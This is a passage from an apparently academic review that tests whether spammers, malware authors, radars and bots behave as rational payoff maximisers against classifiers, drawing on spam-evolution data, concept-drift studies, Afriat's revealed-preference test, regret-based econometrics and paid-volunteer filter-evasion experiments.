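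This is a serious gap for a behaviour check, though only a nuisance for filtering. Even a successful estimate would only have been the value at which the filter works best, which may not equal what spammers actually spend.

With these fixed values, they counted how many words the simulated adversary added and deleted in the average email. For logistic regression on the ESP mail, it added 22.5 words to a spam message and deleted 31.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.0 in a legitimate message. In all four collections and for both equilibrium classifiers, at least 96% of the edits fell on spam. The model would have allowed the adversary to rewrite legitimate mail too, and Brückner and colleagues took the result as a sign of realism, since most honest senders don't alter their writing to please a filter. (They thought that senders of newsletters might be an exception.)

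However, the payoff makes this result very likely. It rewards the modelled sender for every message delivered, and legitimate ones mostly get through anyway, so changing them gains little. The threshold example showed the same pattern, where items below 10 didn't move. The counts also depend on the value chosen for $\rho_A$, and they include fractions of a word because the solver moves each email through a continuous space. Brückner and colleagues didn't count the edits that real spammers made over the same years, so we can't tell whether 22.5 additions is too many or too few.

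### Fifteen months below the maximum

Liu and Chawla came closer to checking how adversaries behave, because they calculated payoffs for what spammers had done. Using about fifteen months of spam, they compared the adversary's gain from each month's shift with the gain at the equilibrium their genetic algorithm had found. Every month's gain was below the equilibrium gain, from which they inferred that spammers shift their data randomly.

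The inference doesn't follow. In their game the adversary leads, so its equilibrium gain is the highest value of $W(s)$, the payoff from a shift $s$ after the learner's reply. If $s_m$ is the recorded shift in month $m$ and the model allows that shift, then

$$W(s_m) \le \max_s W(s)$$

whatever the spammers were thinking. The inequality holds for a spammer who plans carefully and slightly misjudges the filter, and it holds for one who picks words with dice. A month with a gain above the supposed maximum would have been informative, but about the algorithm. It would have exposed a search that had stopped too early, as happened with their synthetic table.

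If the computed maximum is correct, a gap this large means the spammers weren't maximising exactly this payoff with full knowledge of the game. Random shifting could explain the low gain, but the spammers may also have had higher costs than those in the model, known less about the filter, or faced filters that didn't react as the modelled learner does.

A fairer test would compare each recorded shift with many random shifts of the same size. If spammers shift at random, a month's gain should land among the best 5% of random shifts about once in twenty months. The chance of four or more such months in fifteen would be about half a per cent, so four would be good evidence that spammers were not shifting at random. But this calculation assumes the months are independent, which they aren't if a campaign runs for half a year.

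Treating all spammers as one player can also make rational senders look irrational. Suppose two items from the threshold example belong to different senders and start at 12 and 16. If both senders respond rationally, the first moves to 10 and the second stays. The average score falls from 14 to 13, so the recorded shift is 1. A researcher who fits one common shift to the month's data would apply that shift to both items, putting them at 11 and 15. The filter would still block both, for a total payoff of −0.4, whereas the senders' actual moves earned 0.6.

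### What happens to a trick after filters detect it

A simpler question is whether spammers drop a trick once filters detect it. Pu and Webb studied this in 2006 and described two patterns. In "extinction", spammers abandon a trick after some time, and in "co-existence", they keep using it although filters detect it. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 spam messages spanning five years. They formally defined both patterns and added a third group for complex trends.

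In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied filters as well as spam. They used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of rules, each of which looks for one trick and adds to a message's spam score if it finds it. They ran six releases of the filter, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010, and compared how common each trick was before and after a rule for it appeared.

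| Trick | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |

Most tricks became rarer after a release included a rule against them. Calais Guerra and colleagues attribute this to spammers noticing that filters had begun to detect the tricks. That is plausible, particularly because anyone can download SpamAssassin and test a message before sending it. But some of the decline would have occurred even if spammers had paid no attention, because developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak is more likely to decline than to spread further, whatever made it popular. For example, the January 2007 release would have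 been the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Its developers had been looking at spam from 2006, so it would have fitted that year best even if spammers had not reacted to it.

The lists of extinct and surviving tricks have a similar problem. Calais Guerra and colleagues rank tricks by how many percentage points their share of spam changed. All ten extinct tricks on their list started at 11% of spam or more, and all ten survivors started at 3% or less. A trick that appears in 1% of spam can't fall by more than one point, so it could never have been on the extinct list.

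Timing can help separate the explanations. Pu and Webb attributed the decline of one trick, hiding words in a message's HTML code, to better filters. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in the June 2004 release, and took this as support for that explanation. But by their own account the decline had begun about half a year earlier, at the end of 2003. Other filters may have detected the trick by then, or the campaigns that used it may have been ending.

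A trick that returns when its rule is removed would be stronger evidence, because few other causes would make a trick fade when a rule is added and return when it is dropped. The data contain a possible example. The 2009 release dropped 253 old rules, and the share of spam that the 2007 release handled best rose in 2010. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed the weakness and gone back to an old tactic. But the 2010 data end in February, so the rise is based on two months of mail.

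Much of the spam hardly changed. Among messages grouped by which filter releases caught them, one group made up about 20% of spam at the end of the period, although all six releases recognised most of it. Another made up almost half, although the two newest releases caught at least 99% of it. The paper also describes Terry Sullivan's earlier analysis of 2,500 messages, which led him to call the volatility of spam a myth. In that analysis, a component that stayed constant over time captured 70% of the information and a changing one only 16%.

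These senders resemble the lazy spammer who was missing from Dalvi and colleagues' experiment. They aren't necessarily irrational, because sending another million messages costs very little and a blockable message can still earn money from recipients with old filters or none. But they matter for the learner. Calais Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter built against a single evolving opponent may learn the new tricks and let the old ones back in, and they suggest combining old and new filters.

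Their messages come from spam traps, which are addresses that no person uses, so everything sent to them is unwanted. A spam trap catches senders who mail every address they can find. It is likely to miss a sender who chooses targets carefully, and such a sender may also take more care to evade filters. Wang, Irani and Pu, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, examined 5.1 million messages up to 2013, but these came from the same archive, so the added messages don't correct for this.

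### When the collection creates the drift

Malware researchers use the general term concept drift for such changes, meaning that the data a classifier meets come to differ from its training data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes research on drift, which measures how much accuracy classifiers lose, from research on malware evolution, which examines the changes themselves. A loss of accuracy doesn't show why someone changed the malware. According to *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), drift is likely whenever someone significantly modifies a malware family, whatever the reason. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists new functions, disguised code and adaptation to new environments among the causes. Of these, only disguised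 code is mainly a response to detection.

Sometimes the drift comes from the way researchers collected the data. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two large collections of Android apps, APIGraph and Transcendent, both covering 2014 to 2018. Both follow the accepted rules for realistic testing, yet five classifiers all did better on APIGraph. In Transcendent, new malware families steadily replaced those of 2014, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. Someone looking for adaptation would have found rapid change in Transcendent and little in APIGraph.

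The collections differ in where their apps came from and how the apps were dated and labelled. APIGraph counts an app as malware if at least 15 of the antivirus programs on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, flag it, while Transcendent requires only 4. The stricter rule tends to select malware that is easier to detect, which is a drawback for a study of adversaries because it leaves out the apps whose makers were best at evading detection.

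Dates are just as troublesome. Transcendent dates an app by the last change to its code, which the maker can easily falsify. Old malware also keeps circulating. Chow and colleagues repeated Transcendent's sampling procedure on the source archive as it stood in 2019 and in 2025. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already known in 2014. The measured turnover of families in those two years had slowed because the archive had grown. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app appeared in a market. The date of its first submission to VirusTotal is a poor substitute, and for malware from 2023 it matched Google Play upload dates no better than random dates did.

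*TIF* (2025) separates natural drift, in which malware changes without its makers knowing how the detector works, from adversarial drift, in which they use that knowledge to find the best change. This is the right distinction for testing rationality, but *TIF* assumes the recorded changes are natural and leaves adversarial drift for later work. In the records it describes, one malware family, Dowgin, fades away and another, Artemis, appears, which could happen under either kind of drift.

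### Separating new senders from new behaviour

One way to get closer to behaviour is to follow the same kind of attack over time. Suppose 10% of phishing emails about accounts and 50% of those about invoices ask the victim to phone. If invoices go from 20% to 60% of all phishing and accounts make up the rest, the overall share of phone requests rises from

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 18\% \quad\text{to}\quad 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 34\%,$$

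although neither group has changed its behaviour.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, avoid this problem by comparing emails within a theme. They used a language model to label 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026, and compared them with a historical collection that begins in 2015. Among invoice emails, the share asking for contact outside email, such as a phone call, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Emails about accounts kept much the same mix of requests, and only their vocabulary changed, from mailboxes to files and cloud storage.

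A shift between themes cannot explain the change in invoice emails, because it happened within one theme. Criminals may well have replaced links with phone numbers to get past filters, which can check links against a list of dangerous sites. But they may also have found that victims are easier to persuade by phone, or new groups with their own methods may have started sending invoice emails. For malware, *LAMDA* (2025) allows similar comparisons within families, using Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Comparisons within a theme or family can also miss real adaptation. A malware maker who abandons a family because scanners recognise it, and starts another, has responded to the scanners, but the data show only one family replacing another.

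Some changes have hardly any purpose except to get past a filter. Park and colleagues mention that phishing emails routinely contain text that the recipient can't see. Invisible words can't persuade a victim, so the sender must have included them for a program to read. The purpose of a PDF attachment is more ambiguous. Park and colleagues found that emails with a PDF attached have much shorter messages, and that the PDF contains the story instead. This leaves a filter that reads only the message with little to examine, much like putting an advert in an image when the filter scans text, but the sender may also have chosen a PDF because it looks like a real invoice.

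Language models have made rewording easy, which is a separate source of drift. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that by April 2025 such models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks, which typically ask a senior employee to transfer money. The increase began after the release of ChatGPT, so the new tool explains its timing better than a change in filters does. Some spam messages looked like reworded versions of each other, and Barracuda suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past defences and drew more clicks, but reworded copies alone don't show that anyone tracked the results. Emails written by people and by models conveyed about the same sense of urgency, a standard way of putting pressure on victims.

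The clearest evidence of deliberate adaptation comes from watching the adversary's search as well as its result. *Trident* (2026) cites research finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the results, and change the code until no scanner detects it. These developers are plainly responding to classifiers, but it is harder to say whether they maximise a payoff. Someone who stops at the first version that passes may have disguised the program more than necessary, like a sender in the threshold example who moves an item from 12 to 9 when 10 would have been enough.

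## Testing whether observed moves fit any payoff at all

The checks so far all assume a payoff that a researcher chose. If recorded behaviour doesn't match it, either the spammers weren't maximising or the researcher chose the wrong payoff, and Liu and Chawla's fifteen months of spam couldn't show which. Economists face the same problem with shoppers, whose tastes they can't observe. Revealed preference theory, which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, instead tests whether any payoff could explain a series of choices.

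### Two messages that contradict each other

Suppose a filter gives a message 1 point for each sales phrase and 2 for each link, and blocks any message that scores above 4. The spammer wants as many phrases and links as possible, because each brings in customers. Let $(y, z)$ be a message with $y$ phrases and $z$ links. The points act as prices, here (1, 2), and the limit of 4 is the spammer's budget. The spammer sends (0, 2), which uses the whole budget. The provider then changes the prices to (2, 1), and the spammer sends (2, 0), which again scores 4.

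At prices (1, 2), the message (2, 0) would have cost only 2. The spammer could even have added two more phrases to it, but sent (0, 2) instead, so it must value (0, 2) more than (2, 0). At prices (2, 1), the message (0, 2) would have cost only 2, so by the same reasoning the spammer must value (2, 0) more than (0, 2). No payoff that rises with every phrase and link allows both. (A payoff that never changes would explain any choice, which is why the theory excludes it.)

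If the spammer sends (4, 0) at prices (1, 2) and (0, 4) at prices (2, 1), the two choices are consistent. Each message would have cost 8 rather than 4 at the other prices, so the spammer never turned down one in favour of the other. A payoff of $y + z$ explains both choices.

The economist Sydney Afriat extended this reasoning to any number of observations in 1967. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the theorem and a proof. In observation $t$, from 1 to $N$, the prices are $p_t$ and the adversary chooses the bundle $x_t$. The cost of a bundle $x$ at those prices is $p_t \cdot x$, each price times its quantity, added up. Prices are positive and quantities are never negative. Afriat proved that these three statements are equivalent:

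1. Some payoff that rises with every quantity explains all the choices, so that $x_t$ has the highest payoff among all bundles costing no more than $x_t$ at prices $p_t$.
2. There are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of observations $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

3. The choices contain no cycle. Let $a_{ts} = p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$ be the extra cost of $x_s$ over $x_t$ at prices $p_t$. A cycle is a chain of observations that returns to its start, with $a_{ts} \le 0$ at every step and $a_{ts} < 0$ at one or more of them.

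Here $u_t$ is the payoff from $x_t$, and $\lambda_t$ is what one more unit of budget would have been worth in observation $t$. Economists call the no-cycle condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. For the contradictory messages, $a_{12} = a_{21} = -2$, so the inequalities become

$$u_2 \le u_1 - 2\lambda_1, \qquad u_1 \le u_2 - 2\lambda_2,$$

and each payoff would have to be lower than the other. For (4, 0) and (0, 4), both extra costs are +4, and $u_1 = u_2 = 0$ with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ satisfies everything.

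A computer can check the inequalities quickly, since they form a linear program with about $N^2$ constraints and $2N$ unknowns. Any solution also gives a payoff that fits the data:

$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t) \right\}.$$

This is only one of many payoffs that fit, and the data may do little to narrow down the next move. If the provider sets prices of (1, 1) after the messages (4, 0) and (0, 4) and keeps the budget at 4, any message that uses the whole budget is consistent with the earlier two. If the prices are (1, 3) instead, the only such message consistent with them is (4, 0).

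Passing the test also doesn't show that the adversary calculated anything. A spammer who habitually spends half the budget on phrases and half on links makes the same choices as one who maximises $y \times z$.

### How far a series is from passing

One careless choice can make a long series fail the test, so economists also measure how badly it fails. Krishnamurthy describes several measures, which give quite different numbers for the two contradictory messages.

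| Measure | What it reports | Perfect score | Contradictory messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of observations that pass together | 1 | 0.5 |
| Afriat index | Share of the budget that still counts when all budgets shrink equally until the contradiction disappears | 1 | 0.5 |
| Varian index | The same, with a separate share for each observation, averaged | 1 | 0.75 |
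| Minimal cost index | Smallest savings to ignore, as a share of all spending | 0 | 0.25 |

The Afriat index can miss a contradiction. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which calls it the critical cost efficiency index, notes that it may equal 1 for choices that fail GARP when two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose the spammer sends (0, 2) at prices (1, 2), where (4, 0) would also have cost 4, and later sends (4, 0) at prices (2, 1) with a limit of 8. The later choice shows that it strictly prefers (4, 0) to (0, 2), so the earlier choice was a mistake. But shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, excludes (4, 0) from the earlier choice and removes the contradiction, so the index is 1.

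### When a filter's weights are prices

A filter's weights can be treated as prices only if the adversary wants more of what the filter penalises. This is true of links and of the amount a fraudster charges to a stolen card, but not of odd spellings that a spammer uses only to get past the filter. The limit must also constrain the adversary, which it doesn't do for the items in the threshold example that already passed.

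The test requires an adversary who knows the weights reasonably well, wants the same things throughout, and takes the weights as given. A spammer who holds back today so that the provider won't retrain the filter may fail the test despite maximising their payoff over a longer period. The adversaries who act as leaders in the examples of Zrnic and colleagues could fail for the same reason.

Afriat's test can detect an irrational adversary only if the filter has at least two features. With only one, as in the one-score threshold example, every series of choices that uses the whole budget passes.

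The test can also be used with nonlinear filters. Krishnamurthy presents an extension by Forges and Minelli in which $g_t(x)$, the filter's score minus its limit, replaces $p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$ in the inequalities. The analyst must know the score function, which must be continuous and rise with every feature. Many neural networks would not meet that last condition.

### How often random choices pass

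A pass is informative only if an adversary who wasn't maximising would probably have failed. Suppose a spammer picks at random along the budget line, and allow fractions of a phrase or link. At prices (1, 2) with a limit of 4, one-third of the line would also have been affordable at prices (2, 1), and the reverse is also true. Two choices contradict each other only if both fall in those thirds, which has a probability of 1/9. The chance of passing falls as the provider repeats the two prices:

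| Observations at each of the two prices | Random spammers who pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 3% |

These figures depend on how the budget lines cross. If the limit were 10 at prices (2, 1), every message that used the whole budget would cost at least 5 at prices (1, 2), above the limit of 4, and no two choices could contradict each other. The same happens when a provider changes only the threshold and keeps the relative weights fixed. Even years of such data could not be used to test rationality, because every spammer who uses the whole budget would pass.

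Larger changes in the weights don't necessarily make random choices easier to detect. With weights $(1, k)$ and $(k, 1)$ and equal limits, two random choices contradict each other with probability $1/(k+1)^2$, which is 1% for $k = 9$ and 23% for $k = 1.1$. But at $k = 1.1$ the rejected message's weighted total is at most 9% lower than the chosen one's, so a small measurement error can create or hide the contradiction.

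### Radars as maximisers

The most developed use of Afriat's test on an adversary concerns radar. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an adversary, a radar that tracks the analyst's drones, is "cognitive", meaning that it maximises a payoff. The analyst sets the prices in the test by choosing how the drones manoeuvre.

In one version, the radar divides its time among three drones. The price of time spent on a drone is how precisely the radar can already predict that drone's position, and the budget is a cap on average precision. These prices are a modelling choice, so a radar that maximises its payoff under some other limit could fail the test.

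In simulations without noise, Krishnamurthy and colleagues generated 50 responses from radars with three different payoffs, and all three radars passed the test. A radar that responded at random failed with high probability.

In practice the analyst measures each response with an error, as $\bar{x}_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$. A true maximiser may then fail, so the noisy test looks for the smallest allowance $\Phi \ge 0$ for which the inequalities have a solution:

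$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \left[\, p_t \cdot (\bar{x}_s - \bar{x}_t) + \Phi \,\right].$$

For a maximiser, this smallest allowance $\Phi^*$ can't exceed

$$M = \max_{s \ne t}\; p_t \cdot (\varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_s).$$

The analyst is assumed to know the distribution of the errors, though not their actual values, and so can simulate $M$ many times. If fewer than 5% of the simulated values exceed $\Phi^*$, the analyst concludes that the radar isn't a maximiser. The test wrongly rejects a true maximiser (a Type-I error) at most 5% of the time.

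There is no similar limit on Type-II errors, in which the analyst accepts a radar that isn't maximising. Krishnamurthy and colleagues state that the radar is a maximiser exactly when $\Phi^* \le M$, but a radar that isn't maximising can also satisfy this inequality. This happens in the earlier example of contradictory messages if the analyst measures (0, 2) as (1, 3). The measured choices pass, so $\Phi^*$ is 0, which is below the M of 3, even though the true choices contradict each other. The 5% guarantee still holds because it requires only that every maximiser satisfies $\Phi^* \le M$, which is true.

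Noise can hide the difference between a maximising radar and a random one. In simulations with three drones, 20 periods and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a tenth of the radar's time), random manoeuvres gave almost the same test result for both radars, and the Type-II error rate was about 100%. An algorithm that adjusted the manoeuvres step by step reduced the rate to about 20%.

The 20% applies to one kind of non-maximiser, a radar that allocates its time according to preferences drawn anew at random in every period. A radar with a more consistent fault, such as always favouring the nearest drone, could be harder to detect, since its choices may fit some payoff.

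A radar that knows about the test can also try to evade it. Krishnamurthy describes how a radar could give up a little performance so that its responses only just satisfy Afriat's inequalities. Some measurement error would then make it hard for an analyst to recognise the radar as a maximiser. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality when the adversary has a reason to look irrational.

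### Groups of drones and bots

*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) extended the noisy test to groups. Several drones respond to a radar, and they count as coordinated if they maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs while keeping the radar's average tracking precision below a shared limit. In simulations with three drones and ten observations, coordinated groups got the highest possible score at every noise level tried, but random groups became harder to tell apart from them as the noise grew.

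The test may not detect coordination, though. As printed, it applies Afriat's inequalities to each drone separately, with nothing linking one drone to another. Three drones that ignored each other and each maximised its own payoff within its own budget would also pass. The simulations didn't include such a group.

Testing is harder in games because each player's payoff may depend on what the others do. In *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015) cite Rahul Deb's result that most data sets are consistent with some Nash equilibrium. They therefore test for a narrower class, concave potential games, in which one shared function, the potential, determines whether any player gains by changing its action.

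Their example is the closest this literature comes to spam. A social network sets up two fake accounts and varies how strictly it demands authentication around each. This strictness serves as the price, and the bots' responses are the numbers of friends and followers they capture. With three bots and 20 observations, adjusting the strictness reduced Type-II errors to about 30%, with Type-I errors below 5%. But the bots were programs written to maximise a potential, and the ordinary users were programs that acted at random. The experiment shows that the test can distinguish these two kinds of program, but not whether real bots maximise anything.

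Gharehshiran and colleagues also used real data on electricity consumption in ten zones of Ontario over 79 days. No zone passed Afriat's test on its own, and four still failed after an allowance for noise. All ten together passed the test for a potential game. They take this as a sign that the zones were playing one, but the joint test is also easier to pass than the individual tests. With two observations, one zone whose choices don't contradict each other is normally enough for the whole group to pass, because the solver can give that zone as much weight as necessary.

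No published study appears to have applied Afriat's test to recorded spam, fraud or malware. The test would need the filter's weights in each period and the same sender's responses. The six SpamAssassin releases that Calais Guerra and colleagues ran could supply six sets of weights, but a random spammer passes a test with six observations about half the time if three are made at each of the two prices in the example above.

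### Low regret

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, ask less of the player's behaviour. They don't assume an equilibrium or a best response in every round, only that the player does about as well as a no-regret method would. Let $a_t$ be the adversary's action in round $t$, $f_t$ the classifier it faced, and $v$ the unknown part of its payoff. Its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ if, for every fixed action $a'$,

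$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} u(a_t, f_t; v) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} u(a', f_t; v) - \varepsilon.$$

They call the pairs $(v, \varepsilon)$ that satisfy this the rationalizable set. Unlike Afriat's test, this approach requires the researcher to know the form of the payoff, with only $v$ unknown.

Suppose an item in the threshold example starts at 12, and passing is worth an unknown amount $v$. The threshold is 10 in eight of ten weeks and 9 in the other two, and the spammer moves the item to 10 every week. It earns $0.8v - 0.4$ a week on average. Always moving to 9 would have earned $v - 0.6$, and never moving would have earned nothing. The spammer therefore has no regret if $v$ is between 0.5 and 1, even though it did not respond to the lower threshold in two weeks. If $v$ is 1.5, its regret is 0.1.

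If the threshold had been 9 in four of the ten weeks, no value of $v$ would give zero regret. The smallest regret would be 0.04, at $v = 0.6$. Any behaviour fits if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so a researcher has to judge whether 0.04 is small compared with what was at stake.

An adversary can also have low regret without having learned anything. Against the equilibrium filter in the text-and-image game, a spammer who always uses images does about as well as one who tosses a coin. Neither could have done noticeably better with another fixed choice, so both have almost no regret. Conversely, an adversary who leads can have high regret even when it plays rationally. It may show restraint to keep the classifier lenient, but the comparison holds the recorded classifiers fixed and therefore counts that restraint as a missed opportunity.

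Researchers have applied the method to online advertising auctions, where $v$ is what an advertiser would gain from a click. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) shows the rationalizable sets of the nine bidders who changed their bids most often in each of six markets. Records from real markets don't show what a click was worth to each bidder, so they can't confirm the estimates. Nisan and Noti ran a controlled auction to check the method (*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, 2016). Players with high valuations kept their regret low, but those with low valuations bid far too much. A researcher who assumed low regret could mistake those bids for evidence of higher valuations.

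## How people and language models respond compared with the formula

Nisan and Noti assigned the valuations themselves, so they could tell that some players bid too much. The same method works for classifiers. If researchers write the payoff formula and pay people according to it, they can compare what people do with what would maximize their payoff.

### Paid volunteers against a spam filter

For *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) recruited 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each person did one or two tasks, 482 in all. In each task, the participant saw one of ten spam or phishing emails and had 20 attempts to write a version that would get past a filter and still resemble the original. After each attempt, participants learned whether the filter had blocked it and, if not, its score.

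The filter was a naive Bayes classifier that looked at 500 words and was about 91% accurate. Participants didn't know which words it looked at. In half of the experimental conditions, the program also added noise by reversing the filter's decision with a probability of 10%. A blocked message scored zero, and one that passed scored

$$r = 100\,e^{-1.5c},$$

where $c$ measures how far it had moved from the original. Participants earned \$1 plus 4 cents for each point of their best score, so at most \$5. One version of $c$ counted every changed word. The other let people use synonyms, or change one or two letters of a word, without penalty. Participants didn't know which version applied to them.

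In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, a rational adversary sends the lowest-cost version that passes the filter. But the filter blocked 77% of attempts without noise and 82% with it. Ke and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the worst submission for each email got 10 and the best got 100. The average was then 26.87 without noise and 20.29 with it, which they describe as a difference of over 30%. Because the scale starts at 10, the difference is 64% when both averages are measured from that minimum.

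The share of participants' messages that were blocked fell with practice, and it fell faster without noise. Scores on the messages that got through barely improved. After finding a version that passed, participants could have restored the original words a few at a time to see which ones triggered the filter, and each restored word would have earned them more money.

They also made different edits from the spammers that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, who replaced words with synonyms. Less than 3% of the participants' edits did this, while more than 45% replaced a word with one that differed by a letter or two. Some of these words were probably similar by chance, since many short words are only a letter or two apart. But over 22% of the two-letter changes produced something that isn't in the dictionary, which suggests deliberate misspelling.

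People spent longer on their next attempt after their score improved, and less time after several blocked messages in a row. Spending less time may be a sensible reaction to poor prospects, but the formula doesn't allow for an adversary who gets discouraged.

### Why a rational spammer would welcome the noise

Ke and colleagues recommend adding a little noise to real filters. They note that earlier work on randomised defences assumed a fully rational adversary, and argue that noise has added importance against people.

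In their own game, though, noise would have helped a rational adversary who knew about it. An unchanged email has $c = 0$ and scores 100 if it passes. Suppose the filter blocks the original and the reversals are independent. Someone who submits the original 20 times will then get it through at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%,$$

and earn the full \$5 without editing a word. (A footnote says that the first five attempts were practice. With 15 attempts the probability is 79%.) A real spammer who sends a million copies would have about 100,000 of them delivered in the same way.

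The participants didn't know about the noise and kept editing, with an average of almost 46 edits per attempt. If they had written the same messages as the people without noise, the reversals would have lowered the blocked share, because there were more blocked messages to let through than passing ones to block:

$$0.9 \times 77\% + 0.1 \times 23\% = 71.6\%.$$

Instead it rose to 82%. If that figure is based on the decisions participants saw, the filter itself must have rejected about 90% of their messages, since $0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 82\%$. In that case, the share of messages that evaded the filter itself fell from 23% to about 10%, and around half of the messages that got through did so by luck.

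This also suggests how the noise made people do worse. Most reversals made a bad disguise look successful, and people probably built their next attempt on it. Ke and colleagues found that the odds of being blocked were more than 20 times higher right after a reversed decision. Each earlier reversal also multiplied the odds by about 1.5, so the effect lasted.

A perfect reasoner who didn't know about the noise could have made the same mistake. The experiment shows that people do worse than an adversary who knows the filter, but not whether the cause is poor reasoning or missing information.

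### A model of the participants

Ke and colleagues then built a simulated adversary from the data. For each of the filter's 500 words, a support vector machine predicts whether the participant will change that word in the next attempt, based on the last two attempts, the feedback on them and the participant's demographic details. A second set of models predicts whether the participant will replace a deleted word.

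The predictions were over 97% accurate, but most of the 500 words are missing from any given email and stay missing, so a model that always predicted "no change" would also be right most of the time. Ke and colleagues didn't consider accuracy enough, so they also let the model write its own series of attempts, starting from the original email, and scored the results.

| Condition | Participants' average score | Model's average score |
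|---|---|---|
| No noise, every change counts | 24.02 | 28.63 |
| No noise, substitutions are free | 30.06 | 31.61 |
| Noise, every change counts | 19.98 | 20.51 |
| Noise, substitutions are free | 20.58 | 21.08 |
| No noise, overall | 26.87 | 29.94 |
| Noise, overall | 20.29 | 20.75 |

The model gets the order of the conditions right and is very close when there is noise. It overstates the effect of noise by 40% (9.2 points instead of 6.6). Without noise, it reproduces only half the advantage people got from free substitutions.

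Its main limitation for a game is that all the data come from one filter. Because the model has a separate predictor for each of that filter's words, it can't predict how people would respond to a filter that uses other words, and a learner needs that prediction to choose a new filter.

It is also unclear how well the participants represent spammers. Ke and colleagues thought it infeasible to recruit enough real spammers. They cite evidence that experiments on Mechanical Turk give similar results to laboratory experiments, but this only shows that the workers resemble other volunteers. Spammers have more practice, can make more than 20 attempts and have more than \$5 at stake. Ke and colleagues also assume that people evade filters largely by hand, which is less plausible now that language models can reword a message in seconds. These differences suggest that real spammers would do better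 than the participants did.

Ke and colleagues didn't compute the best possible evasion, so we don't know how far short of it the participants fell. Computing it should be possible for a filter this simple, but the printed formulas aren't quite enough. A sample screen shows a score of 57, which requires $c$ to be about 0.37, but the printed definition of $c$ gives only whole numbers, so the program must have scaled it somehow.

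### Ten hours to improve an application

In an online survey in September 2024, 100 Americans were asked to advise a relative on how to spend ten hours improving a college application that an algorithm would assess. An accurate bar chart showed them how much weight the algorithm gave to each part, information that was withheld in the spam experiment. Some saw two parts (a résumé and a cover letter), and others saw four (with an interview and a LinkedIn profile added). The weights were either similar or clearly unequal.

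Each of the first four hours spent on a part raised its score by 5 points, each of the next four by 2.5, and each hour after that by 1, so the best plan can be calculated exactly.

| Version | Best plan | People who found it | People who put every hour into one part | Other plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | At most 6 hours on either | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | At most 4 hours on any | 14 | 1 | 10 |
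| Two parts, unequal weights | 8 hours on the résumé, 2 on the cover letter | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 8 hours on the interview, 2 on the résumé and cover letter | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Of the 100, 59 missed the best plan. With similar weights, 35 of 52 found it, but this is poor evidence that they calculated it, because dividing the hours evenly also gives the right answer. With unequal weights, where an even split is wrong, only 6 of 48 found the best plan.

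People strongly favored an even split. In both cases, their average allocation moved less than a third of the way from an even split to the best plan. With two unequal parts, they gave the résumé about 5.9 hours, compared with 5 for an even split and 8 for the best plan. With four, they gave the interview 3.9 hours, compared with 2.5 for an even split and 8 for the best plan.

The researchers who ran the survey suggest that people underrate large weights and overrate small ones. Hours five to eight on the résumé are worth half as much per point of weight as the first hours on the cover letter, so someone who stops at six hours is acting as if the résumé counted less than twice as much as the cover letter. The researchers acknowledge that people may also dislike leaving any part untouched. With four unequal parts, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where every hour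 was wasted. Others seemed drawn to the part with the lowest starting score. Among people who saw similar weights, those who made mistakes gave too many hours to the résumé, which started at 40 points while the cover letter started at 60.

Participants also had little reason to work it out, because they were paid \$16 an hour regardless of how good their plan was.

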